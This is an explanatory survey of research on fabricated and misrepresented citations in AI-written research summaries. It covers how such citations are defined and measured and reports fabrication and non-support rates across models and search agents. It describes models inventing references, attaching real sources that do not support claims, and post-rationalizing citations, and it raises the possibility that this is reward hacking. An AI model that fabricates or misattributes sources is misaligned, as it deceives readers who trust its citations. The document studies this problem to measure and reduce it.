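# Fabricated citations and misrepresented sources in AI-generated research summaries

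## What can be wrong with an AI-written citation, and how is it measured?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many people have used them to summarize research since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. A user types a question and gets back a few paragraphs or a long report, with references. Some of those references are to works that do not exist. More often, the work exists but does not say what the summary reports. Invented references have since appeared in court filings, journal articles and official reports.

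Researchers disagree about what causes bad citations. Some suspect that training pushes models toward answers that look well sourced, because graders reward that appearance and seldom open the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises this possibility in its title. More ordinary explanations are that the model lacks the information, that it supplies the ten references a user asked for whether or not it has ten, or that it mixes up sources when given too many. Deciding among these explanations requires counting bad citations, and the counts depend heavily on how one defines them.

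### Five questions about one citation

Suppose a summary contains this sentence, with imaginary authors and journal: "According to Marsh and Oyelaran (2021), in the *Journal of Walking Medicine*, adults who walked 8,000 steps a day had 40% fewer strokes than adults who walked 4,000."

**Does the source exist?** A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist, such as an article nobody published, a case no court decided, or a web page that was never online.

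**Are its details right?** If Marsh and Oyelaran did write the article, but in 2019, the citation has a bibliographic error, and a reader can still find the work. Studies differ on where such errors end and fabrication begins. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title joined to another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It compares the title, authors, identifier, venue and year with the published record and labels the citation fake if any of them fails to match, with some tolerance for papers that first appeared as preprints.

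Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, sorted faulty references into 14 types and used them to test citation-checking tools. Four of the types describe a real work with wrong details. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting those four as fabrications, a different tool ranked first. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) argues for keeping the types apart because an editor should correct a wrong year, reject an invented paper, and sometimes record that the evidence is inconclusive.

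**Is it on the topic?** A cited article might exist, with every detail correct, but be about a different subject from the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether the link opens, whether the page deals with the subject of the claim, and whether the page supports the particular facts.

A citation can point to a real article that doesn't support the claim. For example, a summary might cite an article for the claim that people who walk more have 40% fewer strokes, when the article reports 14% fewer, or 40% fewer only among women. The citation is then unsupported, and the article is a misrepresented source because the summary gets its content wrong. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations backed by the US standards institute NIST, grades support as full, partial or none. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval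 Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer stating that landmark events such as Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonate, though inequality remains a concern. The cited passage was graded as partial support because it covers Robinson and integration in sport but not the whole sentence.

**Did the model use the source in writing the claim?** Unlike the other four questions, this one can't be settled by reading the source, because it concerns what happened inside the system. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model naming the capital of Germany. It can produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite whichever supplied document happens to mention Berlin. They call this post-rationalization. The citation may be correct and useful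 to the reader but still misrepresent where the statement came from.

Wallat and colleagues test for post-rationalization by planting words from a model's answer in another document and checking whether the model cites that document instead. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small open model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

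Wallat and colleagues, using a much larger model, found that up to 57% of citations followed the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found 14% on questions from the same collection. They also ran a control without the planted words to check that the planting itself moved the citation. Neither figure is close to zero, but the gap between them has no single explanation because the studies used different models and counting rules.

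*When fluency outpaces provenance*, which deals with health information, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A small, old study can exist, support the claim it is cited for, and still be a poor basis for a decision about treatment.

### Where the citation comes from

A chatbot without access to documents writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, based on statistical patterns in the titles, names and years it was trained on. The result is usually correct for a famous paper, but for an obscure subject it may combine a plausible title with the names of real researchers in the field and a journal that publishes such work. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly gave broken links and made-up titles and authors.

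A search-augmented model starts from retrieved text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software turns the user's question into a search query, collects pages or passages, numbers them and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them by number. The passages normally exist because the search supplied them, so the more likely error is that a passage does not support the sentence that cites it.

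Other systems, however, add citations after writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe some that search for sources only after writing, and others that retrieve documents, write the answer, and then run a second search for citations. In both designs, the citation cannot show where the statement came from. Search does not eliminate fabricated references, either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that all ten systems in one test produced links with no trace of ever having existed.

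A deep-research agent splits the question up, then repeatedly searches and opens pages, using what it has found to guide the next search, before writing a long report. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, two such agents gave about 41 and 113 links per question, compared with 3 to 24 for search-augmented models. When an agent writes its report, it can put a figure from one page next to the address of another. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents also combine patterns from the addresses they have retrieved into new addresses that lead nowhere, but the researchers could not inspect the commercial products to check.

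### What training rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model. Given the opening of a scientific article, it will eventually write a reference list, because scientific articles have them. The training score improves when the predicted text matches the real text, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a reference exists.

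Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other models have written. Preference training comes next, in which graders pick the better of two answers to the same question. Graders are slow and costly, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers get high scores from it.

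That adjustment is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The score can come from human preferences, from a program that checks the final result of a mathematics problem, or from another language model that grades a research report against a list of criteria. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) points out that this LLM judge then acts as the reward model.

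If graders like answers with references but rarely open them, a real reference and an invented one would get the same score, and both may score higher than saying that no reliable reference can be given. Training on such scores would favor citations whether or not they are real. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model does well on the measure used in training but worse at what the measure was meant to capture. Whether this happens with citations has to be tested empirically.

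Khan and Bhuyan compared a post-trained model with three search agents that other groups had built from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding the right answer. All four models received the same five passages for each question. The agents' citations followed planted words about as often as the original model's did, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment had enough questions to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points. The extra training therefore did not noticeably improve the citations, though the models were small and the experimenters had switched off the agents' own searching to keep the comparison fair.

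### Precision and recall

Two numbers summarize how well the citations in a text do their job:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{claims that need a source}}$$

For example, a report might make 10 claims that need sources and include 12 citations. If 9 of the 12 citations support their claims, precision is 9/12, or 75%. If the citations fully support 7 of the 10 claims, recall is 7/10, or 70%.

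Precision and recall can change independently. If the writer deletes the three bad citations, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 70%, because the same three claims still lack support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of AI search products, gives the opposite example of a text that cites every web page after every sentence, which would have high recall but very low precision. The TREC evaluations adapted the paper's two measures. The paper also combines precision and recall into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is about 72% for the report above before the deletion.

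Citations are harder to count when each supports only part of a claim. For example, a sentence might credit cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so Liu and colleagues count both citations as good. They give a partly supporting citation no credit if the claim's citations together don't fully support it, or if another citation fully supports the claim alone. *Wyvern* (2026) reaches much the same result with a removal test. The cited sources must support the claim together, and each citation must either support it alone or leave the claim without full support when removed.

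TREC instead gives half credit for partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has one citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 75%, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 50%. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the same answer would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 33%.

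Systems in the 2024 TREC round could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but to save labor, the assessors judged only the first. The scores therefore miss faults in later citations, and precision and recall are identical whenever every sentence has at least one citation.

Evaluators must also decide which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exclude little except the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Wallat and colleagues show how an answer can include citations where the user doesn't need them. A user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, but none for "three months", the fact the user wanted. Such an answer could still have a citation precision of 100%, because every citation it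 includes could support the words it is attached to.

### How the checks are run, and how they fail

To find fabricated references at scale, software extracts the title, authors and year from each reference and searches bibliographic indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex for a match. Loose matching can accept a fake whose title closely resembles a real one, like the test references Shi and colleagues built by replacing one technical term in a real title with a related one. Real works can also be mistaken for fabrications if the matching is too strict or the index has gaps. Kim and colleagues stress that the indexes cover different, incomplete parts of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from one of them.

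In a test by Kim and colleagues, the language model GPT-5.1, with access to several indexes, caught 97% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 48% of the sound ones, largely because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no match. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, the 2% share that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the model would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 470 sound references. A two-step checker, in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and a language model looks only at the rest, caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues wrote that program alongside the test, so they treat its result as a best case.

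Even in careful research, a database lookup alone can be an unreliable test for fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, automated verification matched human checkers' labels on only 46% of a sample, in part because it could not distinguish works that do not exist from works missing from its databases. The study therefore used a language model with web search to recheck 31,980 doubtful citations. It did not recheck citations that the software had passed as real, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but that the study reports failed on the new collection. The results therefore still include some real citations labelled as fabricated and some fabricated ones labelled as real.

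To test a link to a web source, a program requests the address and records whether a page comes back. A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues search the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as invented if it holds none.

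Many publishers block automated visitors, so a live article can return an error. Rao and colleagues set blocked pages aside, and 99.7% worked when they tried them in a real browser. Onweller and colleagues count blocked pages as failed links, so a blocked article lowers the score in their study but not in Rao's. Gaps in the archive cause a different error, because a real page that vanished without being archived looks the same as an invented one. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but this error raises those rates.

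*Judging support.* Neither method checks whether the source supports the claim, so a person or, increasingly, an LLM judge compares the claim with the source's text. In the TREC 2024 study, human assessors and GPT-4o graded the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage and agreed on 56% of them. The humans chose "no support" 2,338 times. GPT-4o chose it 1,211 times and often chose partial support instead.

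Thakur and colleagues had another person, who had no stake in either verdict, reassess a sample of the disagreements. In this part of the study, that person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%, so the disagreements do not by themselves show that GPT-4o was too lenient. Some assessors had missed a supporting line in the middle of a passage. Others had apparently relied on their own knowledge of the subject and found support where the passage had none.

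An LLM judge was also more lenient than researchers in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). They agreed on 69% of claims and 75% of citations, and in 85% of the discrepancies the judge marked full support where the researchers did not. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75% and 81%. On balance, a support rate from an uncalibrated LLM judge is more likely to be too high than too low, but the judge's instructions can make it too low. Onweller and colleagues, for example, instruct their fact-checking judge to fail a citation whenever the evidence is uncertain. A judge may also receive only part of a source. Their topic judge gets the first 5,000 characters of a page, and a paywalled page may provide little more than an abstract.

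Even a better LLM judge, or a group of them, has to be calibrated against some human-checked labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compares eight LLM judges on 1,248 decisions that people had reviewed. Some judges scored about equally well overall but differed substantially in how often they passed bad citations and failed good ones. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), taking a majority vote does not help much either, because a vote among judges with arbitrary thresholds is as arbitrary as the thresholds.

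These errors affect rankings less than individual verdicts. In both TREC rounds, the LLM judge ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order as humans did, while scores for single questions scattered widely. A finding that one system cites better than another under the same judge is somewhat reliable. The exact percentage is less reliable, and the verdict on any single citation is the least reliable of the three.

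### Rates that do not compare

Even if every citation is checked perfectly, two error rates may measure different things. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. A headline could use either figure, but there is no formula for converting one into the other, because the result depends on how long the answers are and whether the unsupported statements cluster. If 30% of statements were unsupported at random and every answer had five statements, 83% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. If the unsupported statements were instead concentrated in answers that had no supported ones, the figure would be 30%.

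The rate of invented references also depends on whether declined questions are counted. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions and give one reference per answer. Model A answers all 100 and invents 20 references. Model B declines 60, answers 40 and invents 12. B has a lower rate than A per question asked (12% against 20%) but a higher rate per question answered (30% against 20%). The rate per question asked is more relevant to someone worried about how many invented references get into circulation, and the rate per answer is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a reference from B.

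Real systems differ by this much in how often they decline to answer. The models that Khan and Bhuyan tested declined between 15% and 52% of questions. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the search engine NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of queries, while its three competitors answered nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues thought that skipping hard questions might inflate NeevaAI's scores, but found that it did not.

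## How often do models invent references when they answer from memory?

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing references. The models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, could not search the web. For each reference, they had to give the title, authors, journal and year, plus either the article's number in PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers) or its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign).

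The researchers looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes and checked close matches by hand. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper, which the study counts as fabricated. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. Because the rates vary so widely, the overall figure depends heavily on which models were tested. The five models released in 2026 gave fabricated titles in 35.3% of their responses.

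Many references to real papers also contained errors. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such references about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%. No model gave a fully correct reference, including bibliographic details, in more than 54.6% of its responses.

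The test was harder in one respect than an ordinary request, because in 50 of the 69 passages the deleted reference was itself a fabrication, which members of the same team had found while auditing published papers. Some of those passages may have no fitting source, in which case a model could only decline or get it wrong. The other 19 passages had real references and served as controls. Topaz and colleagues report that adjusting for the type of passage changed little, but the adjustment only gave every model the same mix of the two types, so it doesn't show what the rate would be on ordinary passages alone. The models were not repeating the old fabrications, because the titles they produced bore little resemblance to the originals.

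### The effect of declining

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the time, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. It answered the remaining 47.9%, so its rate among answered prompts is

$$\frac{10.2}{100 - 52.1} = \frac{10.2}{47.9} = 21.3\%$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3% of prompts, so its rate among answered prompts is also about 13%. Opus 4.8 therefore has a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5 across all responses but a higher rate among answered prompts.

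Per 100 prompts, Opus 4.8 gave about 10 fabricated references and 38 references to real papers. Sonnet 4.5 gave 13 fabricated references and at least 84 to real papers, though these often listed the wrong co-authors. Switching from Sonnet to Opus would therefore avoid about three fabrications but lose about 46 references to real papers. The exact difference is uncertain because the models did not all receive the same passages equally often, but it isn't clear that the model with the lower fabrication rate is more useful.

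Few models decline at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14.9% of responses, and each of the other 24 models declined in fewer than 3%.

### What the prompt demands

Some tests do not allow a model to decline a request for references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. The prompt included instructions not to apologize or return an empty list. The researchers' software could not trace the titles of half of the roughly 332,000 references. The untraceable share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

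Those figures combine runs with and without web search. The range without search is almost the same, 14.7% to 95.3%, but the difference is larger for some models. GPT-5's rate was 42.5% without search and 50.9% across all its runs.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent increase in the rate of invented references when they asked models for 30 references instead of 10. An increase would be expected if models invented references mainly to reach the number requested. However, even the request for 10 gave the models no option to list fewer.

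In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, mostly the smaller ones in their families, for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics, and told them to cite only papers they were confident exist. Across 69,557 citations, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than most of the others, and Naser suggests that its training may have taught it to cite only when confident.

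The rates for answers from memory may be higher than these, because the totals seem to include some prompts that only asked the model to pick five papers from a supplied list. Including those picks would explain why Naser's separate rates for requests for "recent" and "seminal" work are both well above the rate for the whole collection, which would be impossible if all the citations came from those two kinds of request. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret, but all ten models fabricated more when asked for recent work.

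Naser also collected 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for references, under instructions that explicitly told the models not to cite anything. The answers contained no citations, and Naser concluded that the request to cite induces fabrication. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. Measuring how often models give references unasked, and how many of those they invent, would require instructions that don't mention citations.

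Models can invent references even when told not to. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned off web search and asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. The prompt told the models to avoid fabrication. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written each reference, found that 85 of the 300 did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

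The fabricated references lacked an identifier about twice as often as the rest (54% against 26%). Seifi and Seyfi take this as a sign that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 were partly calibrated, meaning they supplied less detail where they were less likely to be right. If so, the models gave references despite some internal indication that they were doubtful.

### Recent papers and obscure topics

Models also do worse in other tests when asked for recent work. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 questions and asked for five references on each. In one version of the prompt, the references also had to come from a set period ending in 2025, usually about five years long. This cut the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the researchers could confirm from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models almost always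 kept to the dates, so a reader would have to look up the references to find the problem.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern without asking for particular years. About 28% of references dated 2000 were untraceable, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A recent paper may have appeared after the model's training data ended, and even if it didn't, other writers have had little time to discuss it.

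Training data also contains less about obscure subjects. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of references on major depression, which has been studied extensively, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance.

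The effect of narrowing the topic was less clear. When the review covered only digital treatments instead of the whole disorder, the fabrication rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues tested only one model and 176 references, so they could conclude little about such differences. But their main finding agrees with larger tests. In Naser's audit, models did best on artificial intelligence and worst on structural engineering. In *GhostCite*, the average rate was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries.

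A chatbot can answer a broad enough request with famous works alone. In *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026) posed as a student and asked for ten references in each of five whole disciplines, such as cardiology and art history. They tested the free versions of the chatbots in February 2025, so the results describe older products. The study also does not test memory alone, because one of the eight chatbots, Perplexity, is a search product.

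Overall, 39.8% of the 400 references were wrong or fabricated, but the rate was 78% for journal articles and 13% for books. Grok and DeepSeek fabricated no references. At least 80% of their references were books, and the works that several chatbots cited were mostly standard textbooks and classics. Microsoft's Copilot fabricated all of its references, reusing the same ten sets of authors, years and page numbers for all five disciplines and changing only the titles and journals. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista found, for example, that it cited Green and Brown (2013) on both organic photovoltaics and French genre painting.

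Grok's fabrication rate varied widely across three tasks. It fabricated none of its references for the imaginary student, 50% in neurocritical care, and 80% in the computer science runs without search. These were three different versions of Grok, so the task can't explain the whole difference, but it can affect the rate. A student who asks for ten works on art history can be given Gombrich's *The Story of Art*, which many people have written about. A doctor who wants papers since 2020 on seizures that resist anesthesia needs articles that far fewer people have written about, and eight of the ten references Grok-4 gave on that topic did not exist.

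### The same references, counted two ways

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they define failure. Each row of this table applies a broad and a narrow definition to one set of references.

| Test | Broad definition | Rate | Narrow definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, all 26 models | Fabricated, or any detail wrong | 83.4% | Title matches no paper | 55.4% |
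| Seifi and Seyfi, three models | Fabricated, or any detail wrong | 55.0% | No such work | 28.3% |
| Naser, ten models | Match score below 80 out of 100 | 41.7% | Match score below 65 | 17.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet without a date limit | Not confirmed as real | 61.9% | Labelled as fabricated | 15.7% |

Naser's headline rates use the broad definition. Naser scores each reference by comparing its title, authors and year with the closest record in three databases, and counts everything under 80 as hallucinated. But most of the references that failed scored between 65 and 79, and a language model with web search found that 71 of the 75 references it looked up in that band were real. Many of the "hallucinated" references are therefore probably real papers with bibliographic errors. With the lower threshold, the range across models shrinks from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. GPT-5-nano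 also drops from second to fifth in the ranking, and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

Zhao and colleagues classed doubtful references as "unresolved", including 46% of Claude Sonnet's. They checked 35 unresolved references from across the study by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real. They could not settle the other 15. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, about 37% of its references were fabricated, more than twice the share that the software labelled as fabricated.

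*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader measure and reports a hallucination rate of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search. In most of the test, a claim fails if the reference is wrong or if a real source does not support what the model attributes to it. The 60% is therefore not directly comparable with the 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the biomedical test, which used a narrower measure.

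### Newer models

The usual baseline is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The 35.3% for the 2026 models doesn't show that fabrication has got worse since GPT-4, because their task was much harder. They had to fill one particular gap in a biomedical paper, whereas Walters and Wilder chose subjects suited to first-year university students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and let the models choose what to cite.

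Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they mostly favor newer and larger models. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5-mini. But it rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and a smaller rise remains under the looser threshold. Topaz and colleagues found that the smallest model from each developer gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of such references rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 12.9% at 235 billion. Newer models may also do better simply because their training data is more recent.

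For models released since the summer of 2026, the closest evidence comes from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai court cases, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. When answering from memory, the best models almost never cited a nonexistent section of a statute, while weak open-weight models, which anyone can download, often did. The leading models' answers also showed much more knowledge of the law. On the ten-point scale used to mark Thai bar examinations, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.4 without search, and the best open-weight model scored 3.9.

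It's unclear how far this applies to research papers. Sections of a legal code are numbered in sequence, so even a wrong guess often matches a section that exists, while a guessed title for a journal article almost never matches a real one.

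## How reliable are the citations of AI search engines and deep-research agents?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI search engines and deep-research agents invented references much less often than models answering from memory. In most of these tests, citations to real pages that didn't support the claim were more common than invented references.

### Dead links and invented links

Rao and colleagues (April 2026) checked the links in reports that AI products wrote in 2025 for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks from specialists in 22 fields. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Rao and colleagues count links with no copy there as invented.

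| System (2025) | Links | Dead, archived copy | Dead, no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 0% | 5.4% |
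| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep-research agents invent links more than twice as often as search-augmented models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied 73% of the agents' links:

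$$\frac{11{,}309 \times 13.3\% + 4{,}121 \times 3.5\%}{11{,}309 + 4{,}121} \approx 10.7\%$$

OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search-augmented models, including all four from OpenAI. Google's agent had nearly three times the rate of the same model with ordinary search. Because one agent did better than its maker's simpler products and the other did worse, the test can't show that multi-step research causes fabrication. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have restricted its agent to citing addresses it had opened.

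None of the roughly 110 dead links from OpenAI's four search-augmented models had an archived copy, while about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent did. If the search-augmented models had copied the addresses from a slightly outdated search index, some of those pages should have been archived too. Rao and colleagues think it more likely that the models composed the addresses themselves.

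The upper end of the 3% to 13% range depends on which systems the researchers included. They had reports from 23 systems but excluded 13. Three of those were excluded because they seemed not to have searched the web at all, and all their links looked invented. The range is therefore based on about 23,000 links, fewer than half of the 53,090 given in the paper's abstract.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues put questions from experts in 32 fields to three models with search. About 9.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for GPT-5.1 rises to 10.4% without its many Reddit links, which the researchers counted as working after spot checks. Medicine was a weak field for all three models, and worst for Claude, with 17.4% of links dead compared with 4.0% in mathematics. However, the researchers took the links from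 records of what the search tools returned, not from the models' answers, so a dead link is more likely to come from an outdated search index than from the model inventing it.

Newer models seem to invent few links when they work inside a well-built agent. In a May 2026 study, Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models in the same agent. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened. Invented links normally fail to open, so they can't have made up more than about 6% of any leading model's total. GPT-5.4 had almost no invented links.

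Invented identifiers were rarer still in biomedicine. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unresolved research questions. In results from June 2026, about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the software treated records as missing when overloaded databases temporarily refused requests.

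GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two models. About 15% of the identifiers it gave did not exist, and most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied from memory. The models also didn't always use their search tools. On one set of especially hard questions, GLM-5.1 gave 65% of its answers without searching, and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62%. Some of these answers were refusals, and others were recited from memory.

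According to Rao and colleagues, an earlier medical test by Wu and colleagues found that models with search did not invent links, while only 40% to 70% of links were valid when models had no web access. But Rao and colleagues tested more products and subjects, so their results are the better guide to search products in general, at least for 2025.

### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC also checked the subject and facts of the cited pages. The table shows eight of the leading models.

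| Model | Link opens | Right subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

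Almost all of GPT-5.4's links lead to working pages about the right subject, but about half of its citations fail the factual check. A reader would have to compare the text with the pages to notice. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, came second.

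The factual scores are probably too low in absolute terms. The judge was instructed to fail uncertain citations, and two other rules made the test stricter. If several sentences had no citation but the next one did, the software applied that citation to all of them. The judge also assessed each citation alone, so both citations in the earlier cycling example could fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would pass both. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, and Onweller and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

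The number of questions is also unclear. The paper lists 130, but the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. No whole number out of 130 gives 83.3%, so the models were probably tested on fewer questions. The wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the models in the middle of the table may be.

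Jeong found a lower rate of outright failure. Of the citations in *OpenBioRQ* that led to a real paper, 15.9% did not support the claim at all. In response to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model's answer gave an efficacy of about 91% and the identifier of a real article. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A reader who looked up the identifier would find a genuine medical paper and would have to read its title to notice the problem.

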